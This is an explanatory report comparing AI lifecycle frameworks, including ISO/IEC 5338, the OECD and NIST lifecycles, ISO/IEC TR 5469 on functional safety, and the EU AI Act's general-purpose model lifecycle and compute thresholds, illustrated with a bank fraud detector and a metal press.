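ISO/IEC 5338 "does not prescribe a specific life cycle", and its diagrams of stages are examples. But to conform, an organisation must implement all the processes, activities and tasks in the document. It may omit only those that are not relevant to the AI system, and it must justify and document each omission. The conformance requirements of 15288 and 12207 also apply.

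These statements are compatible because one concerns the order of the work and the other its content. The bank can arrange the processes as it likes, but the only ground the clause gives for skipping one is lack of relevance, so the bank can't skip disposal just because the project has run out of money.

Which processes count as relevant is less clear. A company that trains its model entirely on data might want to omit knowledge acquisition, in which an engineer usually writes down what experts know. According to a note in the standard, knowledge acquisition is an important part of machine learning too, so the company would need a good argument for omitting it. The outline of key steps for hand-written models stops at deployment and doesn't include continuous validation. A company with a rule-based fraud filter could cite this outline to justify omitting continuous validation, even though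 its rules would also become outdated as criminals adopted new methods. The conformance clause requires a justification but doesn't require an independent person to accept it, whereas IEC 61508 requires an independent assessor.

The freedom over order also has a different effect in the two standards. Even if a company replaces the sixteen phases of IEC 61508, the requirements still depend on one another. ISO/IEC deliberately describes the processes in 5338 to minimise the dependencies between them and to let one organisation or several carry them out. This is practical in an industry where one company supplies the data, another trains the model and a third deploys it, but it also removes much of what makes a safety lifecycle effective. A developer could train a very capable model first, study its risks afterwards and still show an auditor that it had carried out every process. Some order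 remains because nobody can test a model before it exists, but that order isn't designed to protect anyone.

Organisations that don't need to claim conformance can use only the parts that help them. For the early stages of AI projects, Martins and colleagues chose four processes on requirements and analysis and reduced them to the seventeen activities they considered essential, working with experienced requirements engineers and a data scientist over four weeks. An industrial partner then used the resulting guide in a project that led to a working first version of an AI product. This is some evidence that parts of the processes are useful on their own, but it doesn't show what a company would gain from carrying out all 33 processes.

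### Risk management and safety-critical systems

Risk management is one of the eight technical management processes in ISO/IEC 5338. The standard's diagram of stages covers only the technical processes, so risk management has no stage of its own and runs alongside every stage. The bank considers risks during inception, when it decides whether to use AI, and should consider AI-specific risks again when it reviews its portfolio of projects. The standard refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for more detail on managing AI risks.

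A continuous process has an advantage over a single analysis at the start because AI systems and their uses change. But ISO/IEC 5338 adopts the terms of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, whose broad definition of risk gives injury no priority over late delivery. Its list of processes also has no equivalent of the allocation phase in IEC 61508.

The introduction to 5338 states that systems whose failure could injure people, such as those in health care and traffic control, need the special attention described in ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety. Makers of medical devices have their own software lifecycle standard, IEC 62304, and should consider the AI-specific advice in 5338 together with it.

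ISO/IEC 5338 refers to TR 5469 but doesn't require anyone to use it. 5338 lists four documents whose content forms part of its requirements: 15288, 12207, 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for machine learning systems. TR 5469 appears only in the bibliography, and as a Technical Report it can't contain requirements anyway. A company could therefore build an AI system for traffic control and conform fully to 5338 without reading TR 5469, the document that deals with the system's safety.

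## The OECD lifecycle and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The OECD describes the AI lifecycle in a few lines within a list of definitions, far more briefly than either ISO standard, yet its description has spread widely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built its risk framework around an OECD diagram of the lifecycle, and an annex to ISO/IEC 22989 maps that standard's stages to the OECD's. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, traces most definitions of AI models and systems in standards and regulation to the OECD. It also concludes that the OECD's later revisions worsened the conceptual problems in those definitions.

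### Four phases in 2019

In 2018 the OECD assembled more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society to prepare principles for trustworthy AI. The group included a subgroup on the "AI system lifecycle". The full group's paper, *Scoping the OECD AI Principles* (2019), set out the stages of that lifecycle and, according to the OECD, informed the text that governments adopted in May 2019.

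The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) divides the AI lifecycle into four phases. The first, "design, data and models", covers planning, collecting and processing data, and building the model, in whatever order suits the context. Verification and validation come next, then deployment, then operation and monitoring. Retirement is not a separate phase, but the organisation may decide to retire the system at any point during operation.

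The OECD's phases "often take place in an iterative manner and are not necessarily sequential". If the bank from the previous section finds during validation that its fraud detector misses payments made by phone, it can collect more examples of them and still be following the lifecycle. For a frontier model, the first phase would include everything from the first planning meeting to the end of post-training, so it gives little detail about how developers organise that work.

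### Why the OECD drew a lifecycle

The OECD needed the lifecycle to work out who is responsible for an AI system. It addresses its principles largely to "AI actors", whom it defines as those who "play an active role in the AI system lifecycle", including organisations that deploy or operate AI. People therefore need to know what the lifecycle contains to tell whether a principle applies to them.

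The link between stages and people became more detailed in the *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*. In this tool for policymakers, the OECD (2022) describes an AI system along five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, and task and output. A OECD presentation from the same year matches each dimension with a group of actors and one or more stages:

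| Dimension | Actors | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Economic context | System operators | Plan and design; operate and monitor |
| Data and input | Data collectors and processors | Collect and process data |
| AI model | Developers and modellers | Build and use the model; verify and validate it |
| Task and output | System integrators | Deploy |
| People and planet | End users and other stakeholders | None; they use the system or feel its effects |

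The OECD now has six stages because it split the broad first phase of its 2019 lifecycle into three. System operators appear at the start and end of the lifecycle. In our example, the bank decides what its detector is for and later runs it, while another company may do much of the work in between. The OECD says that matching dimensions with stages identifies the relevant actors and so ties the framework to accountability.

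The presentation also warns that the framework is most relevant to specific AI applications rather than generic AI systems. A policymaker can easily describe the economic context of a fraud detector used by one bank. This is harder for the foundation model underneath it, which might also serve hospitals, schools and software firms.

Because some companies matter to AI without taking part in its lifecycle, the OECD's due diligence guidance for multinational companies covers three groups: those that supply inputs for AI development, those that take an active part in the lifecycle (AI actors), and those that use AI in their operations. The last two groups can overlap because the definition of an AI actor includes organisations that operate AI.

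### The 2024 wording

The OECD has revised its Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system, partly because some systems continue to evolve after deployment. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) then rewrote the lifecycle itself:

| 2019 Recommendation | 2022 framework | 2024 Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Design, data and models | Plan and design | Plan and design |
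| | Collect and process data | Collect and process data |
| | Build and use the model | Build models and/or adapt existing models to specific tasks |
| Verification and validation | Verify and validate | Test, evaluate, verify and validate |
| Deployment | Deploy | Make available for use/deploy |
| Operation and monitoring | Operate and monitor | Operate and monitor |
| A decision during operation | No stage | Retire/decommission |

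The new wording adds adapting existing models, making a system available for use, and retirement. The OECD kept the sentence about iteration word for word. It also kept the sentence about deciding to retire a system during operation, so that decision still belongs to the operation phase even though retirement is now a separate phase.

Two of these additions suit frontier models. The lifecycle now covers adapting a model, so it fits a bank that fine-tunes a model built by another company. It also covers making a model available, which is what a developer does when it sells access to a model or publishes its weights without deploying it in any particular business. But the lifecycle puts building and adapting in the same phase, joined by "and/or", even though a frontier developer may spend months on pretraining and the bank only a few days on fine-tuning.

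The revision also says actors should address risks from intentional misuse and from uses outside a system's intended purpose, and make sure that people can override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. Actors should apply systematic risk management to each phase, according to "their roles, the context, and their ability to act". That last condition is sensible, because the bank can't inspect the data from a pretraining run that another company finished a year earlier. But the Recommendation doesn't specify what the developer must tell the bank at the handover and, unlike IEC 61508, doesn't list the documents that one phase must deliver to the next.

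The annex to ISO/IEC 22989 predates this rewording. Most of the ISO stages have a clear OECD counterpart. ISO's inception stage is similar to the OECD's planning, and verification and validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring have nearly the same names in both. Continuous validation and re-evaluation have no separate OECD phase and fit best under operation and monitoring. The OECD counterpart to ISO's retirement stage was only a decision in 2019 but has been a full phase since 2024.

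### How NIST changed the OECD figure

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Congress called for it in a 2020 law. NIST initially used a different lifecycle from the OECD's. The first draft, which the AI security company CalypsoAI quoted in its comments to NIST, had four stages: pre-design, design and development, test and evaluation, and deployment. It listed decommissioning as a deployment activity.

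By the second draft, NIST had switched to the OECD's six stages. A comment from the Center for Inclusive Change, *AI Actors Across the AI Lifecycle*, proposed extra stages for the organisation that buys an AI system, including procurement, deployment by the buyer, and grievance handling. NIST kept six stages and put procurement in an appendix, as a group of tasks for people with the authority to buy.

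NIST describes its final figure as a slight modification of the OECD's. It replaced "economic context" with the more general "application context", and it gave more prominence to test, evaluation, verification and validation, which it abbreviates to TEVV. lmodel's *AiLifecycleStageEnum*, a machine-readable transcription of the figure, lists the work in each stage, and an appendix to the framework describes the people and the testing:

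| Stage | Main work | Examples of actors | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Document the concept, objectives, assumptions and requirements | Product managers, domain experts, funders | Check the assumptions behind the design against the intended setting |
| Collect and process data | Gather, clean and document the data | Data engineers, data providers | Check the assumptions behind data collection and measurement |
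| Build and use model | Create or choose algorithms; train models | Machine learning experts, data scientists | Validate and assess the model |
| Verify and validate | Verify, validate, calibrate and interpret the model's output | Testers separate from the builders | Validate and assess the model |
| Deploy and use | Run a pilot; check compatibility and legal compliance; evaluate user experience | System integrators, software developers | Validate the whole system; test and recalibrate it in production |
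| Operate and monitor | Run the system and keep assessing its effects | Operators, auditors, compliance experts | Monitor; track incidents; look for emergent properties; handle complaints |

Testing therefore starts before the model exists. At the design stage, the bank might check its assumption that customers report fraud within a month, because it will judge the detector by those reports. This arrangement suits continuous evaluation, such as the K2-Horizon team's, better than the OECD's single testing phase does.

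NIST recommends, as a best practice, separating the people who verify and validate a model from those who build it. In the appendix, it adds that verifiers and validators should ideally also be separate from the people who do the other tests. Neither recommendation becomes stricter when the possible harm is greater, whereas IEC 61508 requires more independence at higher safety integrity levels.

NIST's figure has no retirement stage, since it follows the OECD's 2022 version. The framework covers decommissioning among its risk management tasks instead.

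### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

The lifecycle describes the work on an AI system, and NIST groups the work on the system's risks into four functions. These contain 72 subcategories, which mostly describe results that an organisation should achieve.

Govern covers the whole organisation. It includes the policies, training and lines of responsibility that the other functions depend on, and procedures for retiring systems safely. The bank would use it to name the executive responsible for the detector and to keep an inventory of its AI systems.

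Map establishes what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect. The bank would record that a wrongly blocked card could leave a customer stranded abroad. NIST expects this work to support an initial decision about whether to design, develop or deploy the system.

In Measure, the organisation chooses ways to assess the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and tests the system. The bank would measure how often the detector blocks honest customers, and whether it does so more often for some groups than others. NIST also wants organisations to document the risks they cannot or will not measure.

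Under Manage, the organisation acts on the results. It decides whether development or deployment should proceed, ranks the risks and chooses a response to each, such as reducing, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. It also makes someone responsible for switching off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use.

Once a governance structure is in place, an organisation may perform the functions "in any order across the AI lifecycle". NIST expects most users to start with Map after Govern, continue to Measure or Manage, and then repeat the functions as circumstances change. For example, if the bank extended its detector from card payments to loan applications, it would map the new use even though the model was already in operation.

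The functions are still not fully independent. Several Measure tasks refer to risks "as identified in the MAP function", so a team that skipped Map would have nothing to measure. But, as with ISO/IEC 5338, an organisation could train a model first and map its risks afterwards. NIST gives good reasons why risk management should ideally start with planning and design instead. Early decisions about a system's purpose can alter its capabilities and behaviour, and later work may not undo these effects.

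Different organisations may also see different risks in the same model. NIST gives the example of a pretrained model whose developer often doesn't know how others will use it. A company that adopts the model may not recognise that its use creates risks the developer never considered. NIST reasonably concludes that all the actors share responsibility, but that doesn't settle which of them has to find a particular risk.

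NIST does not set a tolerable level of risk. Organisations follow the law and any guidelines for their industry, and where no guidelines exist they define a reasonable tolerance themselves. NIST recommends halting development and deployment when a system presents unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones, until the organisation can manage them sufficiently. This advice would apply to a frontier model in the middle of a training run, but the developer would usually decide which risks are unacceptable.

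NIST acknowledges that using the framework won't by itself give an organisation the right incentives. In the 2023 text, it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work.

### Map compared with the scope and hazard phases of IEC 61508

Map is the function closest to the early phases of IEC 61508. Here are Map's eighteen tasks beside the nearest work in IEC 61508:

| Map task | Nearest work in IEC 61508 |
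|---|---|
| 1.1 Document purposes, users, settings, laws and possible impacts | Phase 1, concept, and phase 2, scope |
| 1.2 Involve people with varied backgrounds and skills | Staff competence rules, in part |
| 1.3–1.4 Record the organisation's goals and the business value | None |
| 1.5 Determine risk tolerances | The tolerable risk behind the phase 4 requirements |
| 1.6 Gather system requirements | Phase 4, safety requirements, in part |
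| 2.1–2.2 Define the system's tasks, methods, limits and human oversight | Phase 1, concept |
| 2.3 Document plans for testing and data selection | Phase 7, validation planning |
| 3.1 Examine the benefits | None |
| 3.2 Examine the costs of errors | Phase 3, hazard and risk analysis |
| 3.3 Specify the scope of application | Phase 2, scope |
| 3.4–3.5 Define operator proficiency and human oversight processes | Phase 6, operation planning, and competence rules |
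| 4.1 Map the risks of components, including those from other companies | Phase 3, hazard and risk analysis |
| 4.2 Identify the controls on those components | Phase 5, allocation, in part |
| 5.1 Estimate the likelihood and size of each impact | Phase 3, hazard and risk analysis |
| 5.2 Collect regular feedback on impacts | Phase 14, operation records, in part |

Only five of Map's eighteen tasks (1.1, 3.2, 3.3, 4.1 and 5.1) closely match the scope and hazard phases. Map is broader than those phases because it also covers business goals, benefits and feedback from people outside the development team. This breadth is useful for AI because a system may harm people who have never used it.

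The Map tasks call for a less thorough hazard analysis than IEC 61508 does. Under IEC 61508, the team analyses the equipment without its protections, whereas task 5.1 doesn't specify whether to estimate an impact before or after counting existing safeguards. A developer could test its chatbot with all the filters on and record a low likelihood of misuse without learning how much that result depends on the filters. No Map task explicitly calls for tracing the sequence of events behind each accident, which would show where a safeguard could interrupt it.

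The two methods also use the results differently. Suppose the detector wrongly blocks 400 cards a month and the bank has decided to tolerate 100. Under the NIST framework, the bank would record the tolerance under task 1.5 and the estimate under task 5.1. Under the logic of IEC 61508, it would also calculate that it must prevent three quarters of the wrongful blocks, and would divide that reduction among the protections. For example, a text message that lets customers confirm a payment might prevent half of the blocks, and a staffed phone line would then have to prevent half of the remaining 200.

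NIST's framework has no equivalent step. In Manage, the bank ranks its risks by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods", so it can legitimately treat a risk later because its budget is tight. For safety risks, one Measure task calls for evidence that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance. The target therefore matters at the end, but nobody has to turn it into a requirement for each safeguard before building the system.

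### Generative AI and the coming revision

NIST adapts its framework to particular settings through documents called profiles. In July 2024 it released the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, which helps organisations identify the unique risks of generative AI and proposes actions to manage them, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. A profile applies the framework's existing functions, so this one does not add a new lifecycle with separate stages for pretraining and post-training. Both would fall under "build and use model" in the 2023 figure.

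In the profile, NIST uses "generative AI" mainly to mean generative foundation models. It also cites a legal definition of a narrower group, dual-use foundation models, which have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in a wide range of contexts. The profile therefore includes a size threshold, which ISO's draft amendment lacks, though parameter count is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

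NIST is revising the framework, but version 1.0 is still the current text. The online edition of *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) carries a notice that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing them would affect Map's second task, which mentions demographic diversity, and a Govern category on the workforce. The lifecycle stages aren't part of the instruction.

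In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft with a four-stage method for organisations to build their own AI evaluations. These stages cover an evaluation rather than a system's life, so the draft adds detail on testing to NIST's lifecycle without changing the lifecycle's own stages.

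The framework's name may change too. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. NIST's web page *Super intelligence*, updated on 30 September, still uses the name "AI Risk Management Framework".

### Where governance documents place the risks

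Researchers at MIT have also used the OECD's six stages from 2022 to sort laws and policies. They used a large language model to assess each document in AGORA, a collection of AI governance documents from the research centre CSET, for its coverage of the stages. A document could cover one stage, several or all of them.

The documents mention risks most often when discussing deployment, operation and monitoring, and less often when discussing data collection and processing. The researchers call this a "post-hoc framing" of risk. They recommend paying more attention to the data stage, so that risk management becomes part of development instead of a reaction to problems in use.

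Some risks, including security weaknesses, loss of privacy and a lack of robustness, appear across all six stages. Societal risks and those specific to frontier AI tend to receive little coverage or appear in only a few stages.

MIT's summary does not give the number of documents, the counts for each stage or the language model's error rate, so the size of the gap is unclear, and so is its cause. If most of the documents are mainly about deployed systems, they will mention most risks at deployment, regardless of their authors' views on data. A rule about deployment can also change earlier work, since a bank barred from deploying a discriminatory detector has a strong reason to check its training data even if the law never mentions data collection.

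That reasoning is weaker for a frontier model, because its developer's staff may use it for months before it is released and deployment rules apply. The six stages also put pretraining and a bank's fine-tuning in the same category, so sorting documents by stage can't show whether governments have written rules for one but not the other.

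## ISO/IEC TR 5469: joining AI development to functional safety

ISO/IEC 5338 refers developers of safety-critical systems to ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report published in January 2024. The report is the standards bodies' main attempt to connect AI model development with the phases of IEC 61508. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged in 2024 under the same title.

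### Three situations

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI around dangerous equipment, which the metal-stamping press and its light curtain can illustrate.

AI can be part of the safety function. Suppose the factory replaces the light curtain with a camera and a neural network that stops the press when it recognises a hand. The network can learn to recognise hands even though no engineer could fully describe what they look like, but the lack of a full description also makes it hard to show that the network is reliable.

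A conventional safety function can also guard equipment that AI controls. For example, the AI may feed metal into a press and set its speed, while an ordinary light curtain stops the press when a hand comes near, whatever the AI is doing. TR 5469 also describes conventional limiters, such as a cap on speed, that keep an AI's outputs within a safe range. If the range is too narrow, the AI behaves just like the limiter and the factory gains nothing from using AI.

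Finally, engineers can use AI to design a safety function. The finished light curtain contains no AI, but an AI tool wrote part of its program.

In all three cases, TR 5469 covers only guards and protective devices, the second of the three steps in Guide 51's order of priority. It offers no method for using AI to design hazards out or to inform users about remaining risks.

### Usage levels and technology classes

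TR 5469 classifies AI on two scales. The usage level describes how closely the AI is involved in the safety function:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example on the press |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system; can make its decisions | A network decides when to stop the press |
| A2 | Part of the safety system; makes no decisions for it | A network warns that the camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development; the resulting function can make decisions | An AI tool writes the program that stops the press |
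| B2 | Used only in development; no automated decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | AI feeds the press and changes how often workers reach in |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | AI on a separate computer counts finished parts |

The technology class describes how well engineers can show that the AI has the properties it needs. Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for classes II and III. Engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that make up for what the standards lack for class II, but not for class III.

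The class depends on whether people can check the result, not simply on whether machine learning produced it. A simple formula can be class I even if a learning algorithm chose its numbers, provided engineers can analyse and verify them. A deep neural network is more likely to be class II or III, although the software libraries that run it may be class I.

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
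| Levels A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing concepts plus extra requirements suited to the level | No adequate methods known in January 2024 |
| Level D | Apply existing concepts | Apply existing concepts | Apply existing concepts |

At levels A1 to C, all learning must take place during development, while at level D the AI can continue learning in use. TR 5469 presents the scheme only as an example. Still, a factory that let a class III network decide when to stop a press would have no recognised way to show that the press was safe.

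A developer therefore has a strong reason to prefer level D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), for example, describes an AI system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, so that operators understand the danger sooner. Its developers assign it to level D because an independent emergency shutdown, built with conventional logic, protects the site whatever the AI predicts. At that level they can use any class of AI and update it during operation. But level C includes AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. If operators trusted a wrong prediction and left a leak alone, the leak might trigger a shutdown that they would otherwise have prevented, so level C seems to fit at least as well.

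### Testing a learned safety function

In conventional safety software, engineers trace each hazard to a requirement and each requirement to a protection, and they usually test each protection separately. In machine learning, training data largely replaces the written specification. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a system that must detect every pedestrian on the road. Its developers would have to define every kind of pedestrian, including people in wheelchairs, before they could trace that goal to detailed requirements.

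Protections learned from data are also hard to separate. If the factory adds pictures of gloved hands to the camera's training data, the network may get better at recognising gloves and worse at recognising bare hands, so the team has to repeat the earlier tests. Developers of frontier models face the same difficulty when training against one kind of harmful answer changes the model's other behaviour.

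TR 5469 suggests statistical testing as one source of evidence. If the camera recognises all of *n* independently chosen hands, the team can be 95% confident that the camera's true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a limit of one miss in 10,000, the team would need to test about 30,000 hands without a miss. The result holds only while the hands in the factory resemble those in the test, and new lighting or a different camera could invalidate it.

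Engineers can also add a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs or unsafe outputs and switches to a safe backup. The monitor may use AI, but the team then has to show that it is sufficiently independent of the network it monitors, because two networks trained on the same pictures could both miss the same unusual glove.

### The mapping between ISO/IEC 5338 and IEC 61508

TR 5469 adapts the functional safety lifecycle to AI, so building the model is one part of a lifecycle that begins with the press and its hazards. The team carries out the IEC 61508 hazard and risk analysis, taking account of the AI traits listed in ISO/IEC 5338. It can develop the model in repeated cycles and rerun earlier validation tests after each change. It should also plan for changes during development by deciding which events would trigger retraining and what people must then do.

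The table of contents includes Annex D, "Mapping between ISO/IEC 5338 and the IEC 61508 series". This is a condensed version of its table:

| IEC 61508 phase | Matching ISO/IEC 5338 processes |
|---|---|
| 1. Concept | Business or mission analysis; stakeholder needs |
| 2. Scope | Stakeholder needs; system requirements |
| 3. Hazard and risk analysis | Risk management |
| 4. Overall safety requirements | Stakeholder needs; system requirements |
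| 5. Allocation | Architecture definition; stakeholder needs; system requirements |
| 6. Operation and maintenance planning | Operation; maintenance |
| 7. Validation planning | Validation |
| 8. Installation planning | Transition |
| 9. System safety requirements | Stakeholder needs; system requirements |
| 10. Realisation | Fourteen processes, including all three that are specific to AI |
| 11. Other risk reduction measures | None |
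| 12. Installation | Transition |
| 13. Overall validation | Validation |
| 14. Operation, maintenance and repair | Operation; maintenance |
| 15. Modification | Maintenance |
| 16. Decommissioning | Disposal |

The table includes all seventeen technical processes in 5338, as well as risk management. It omits the other fifteen processes, such as acquisition, quality assurance and configuration management, although the annex says teams should take them into account. Phase 11 is the only IEC 61508 phase without a counterpart. Functional safety assessment, the independent judgement of whether the protections work, has no row because it is not a numbered phase.

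Matched parts of the two standards can require different work. The annex matches hazard analysis with 5338's much broader risk management process. It matches allocation with processes for requirements and architecture. A team could use those processes to divide the necessary risk reduction among its protections, but 5338 does not require this.

Annex D also puts continuous validation in an odd place, beside system safety validation in phase 10, before the equipment is installed. In 5338, continuous validation runs for as long as the system is in use, so phase 14 would be a more natural match.

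### The successor: ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO and IEC are developing a Technical Specification, TS 22440, in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. According to ISO/IEC, a joint working group brings together the committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety.

All three parts cover roughly the same situations as TR 5469, with two changes in wording. The third situation now includes using AI to verify safety functions as well as to design them. The second refers to the safety of "a system using AI technology" instead of equipment that AI controls. That phrase alone could cover a chatbot, but DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German catalogue entry for Part 1, states that companies are to use the document with the applicable functional safety standards. IEC 61508 would still require them to start from the equipment and its hazards.

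Part 1 will contain requirements on risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures, which a company will have to meet to claim conformity. The catalogue entry lists these subjects but not the individual requirements, so it does not show whether the usage levels and classes will become binding. Part 2 offers guidance and Part 3 gives examples.

The catalogues do not yet list any of the three parts as published. Part 3 had reached the committee draft stage by spring 2026, and its comment period closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The British catalogue still lists TR 5469 as current.

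### A lifecycle for medical devices

Some industries have connected AI to safety rules in their own ways. Carmakers can use ISO/PAS 8800, which, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), adds a step for allocating safety requirements to the AI system. In medicine, *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU* (Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen, 2024) adapts the stages of ISO/IEC 5338 to European device rules, which cover software but did not explicitly address the particular problems of AI at the time.

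Their seven stages match the eight in ISO/IEC 22989, except that research and feasibility replaces inception, and continuous validation and re-evaluation form a single stage. The lifecycle begins with the device's intended purpose, which they call the most important thing to consider at the start of a project. The purpose determines whether the product is a medical device, its risk class, and the clinical benefit it has to deliver, which must exceed the risks.

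Suppose a company wants to build software that examines photographs of the eye and decides which adults with diabetes should see a specialist. The developers can work out from this purpose how accurate the model must be and which patients its training data must represent. They keep the test data separate from the training data, then assess whether the software delivers the intended benefit in the clinics that will use it. After release, they monitor its performance in each setting, since a clinic with different cameras or patients may get worse results. If they retrain the model on new data, they may have to update the test data too. At retirement, they have to tell users, find a replacement and dispose of patient data as retention rules require.

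The intended purpose serves much the same function as the equipment under control in IEC 61508. Developers use it to determine whom the product could harm and what counts as good performance. However, it does not provide a reliability target for each protection. A device that keeps learning also remains a problem because its risks can change after validation.

Granlund and colleagues developed the lifecycle at Solita, a Finnish software company, and report that it helped teams identify risks and prepare documents for regulators. They did not formally evaluate it, so their experience shows that developers can use such a lifecycle, but not that it makes devices safer.

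### Where a frontier model fits

None of TR 5469's three situations describes a frontier model that a company simply offers to the public. The first requires a defined safety function, which a general chatbot does not perform. A customer could build the model into a safety system, but a model that nobody can fully specify or analyse would probably fall into class III.

The second situation comes closest. The developer could treat the model as the source of danger and the filters around it as protections. But the model does not control any particular machine, so the developer has no fixed set of hazardous events for calculating how reliable each filter must be. A safe state is also harder to define. A press is safe once it stops, but stopping a chatbot does not undo the release of instructions that a user has already copied. Many filters are themselves AI models, so they would not count as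 conventional safety functions.

TR 5469 also contains little about deliberate misuse. It covers how to keep a safety function working during an attack on the AI, but not how to control the malicious action itself.

The third situation applies when an engineer asks a frontier model to write code for a reactor's trip system. This is one customer's use of the model, and the developer may never learn about it. It is easier to manage than putting the model inside the trip system, because engineers can read the code and test it with conventional methods.

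TR 5469 becomes much more useful once someone connects a model to known equipment. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposals to use AI agents in power grids, vehicles and communication networks. A grid operator, for example, knows what the equipment can do and can install conventional protection that disconnects a line regardless of the agent's output.

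The developer can help by supplying test results. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation and whether people can interrupt it. These measurements can support a functional safety analysis, but the grid operator still has to work out how many unsafe actions the protections can handle.

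## The model lifecycle in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A chatbot is a system, while the model that produces its answers can also run inside a bank's fraud detector or a hospital's note-taking software. Many rules for systems depend on an intended purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks, so the Act also places duties directly on the model's provider. The provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The model therefore has its own lifecycle under the Act, which ISO/IEC 22989 does not define.

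### When the lifecycle begins

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define the lifecycle as beginning when the large pretraining run starts. All later training by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers merge, compress and retrain models so often that it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

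Under the EU guidelines, a new lifecycle begins only with a new pretraining run. If a developer releases a chatbot model in January and trains it further in June, it is still the same model, and the developer has to keep the documentation up to date and continue assessing the risks. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, by contrast, classifies installing an upgrade as retirement.

The European Commission's guidelines place planning and small experimental runs before the start of the lifecycle, whereas ISO's lifecycle begins with inception and IEC 61508's with concept. The guidelines do not bind companies, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

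### The compute thresholds

The Commission uses training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), as a rough guide to what a model can do:

| Training compute | Other condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10²³ FLOP | The model generates language, or makes images or video from text | The Commission normally treats it as a general-purpose model |
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP | It is a general-purpose model | The Act presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk |
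| Over a third of the original model's compute | Another company modifies the model | That company normally becomes a provider |

Some models below the first threshold are general-purpose, and some above it are not. A model that only transcribes speech, for example, is not general-purpose, however much compute its training used. The second threshold matters most for frontier models. Systemic risks are risks that are specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security on a large scale. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

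Compute accumulates over the lifecycle. If pretraining takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later reinforcement learning takes 3 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the model crosses the threshold. Providers count the compute that generates private synthetic data, including data they throw away. They can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger model that they distil into a smaller one. A capable distilled model could therefore stay below the threshold, and the Commission would have to designate it.

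A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but it cannot use the model's safeguards to support that argument. An IEC 61508 hazard analysis likewise assesses risk without counting safeguards.

### When another company becomes a provider

Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a bank fine-tunes it. The bank would normally become a provider only if it fine-tuned the model with more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than a bank is likely to use. Above that threshold, it would take on the systemic-risk duties and have to notify the European Commission. For a model without systemic risk, a modifier's duties cover only the modification. The Commission expects the threshold to exclude most fine-tuning, according to its *General FAQ*.

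If the bank can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, its limit is instead a third of the systemic-risk threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In this example, knowing the original compute therefore lets the bank use six times as much compute before it becomes a provider.

Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) criticises the rule because institutions have quickly and materially changed what open-weight models can do with far less than a third of the compute. The guidelines leave some room for such cases, since the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the change to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. If the original developer follows the EU's Code of Practice, it also has to make its safeguards robust to fine-tuning attacks, but it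 can't add a safeguard to copies of the weights that others have already downloaded.

### From notification to the release decision

The European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by independent experts, in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is one way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, though not conclusive proof. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk.

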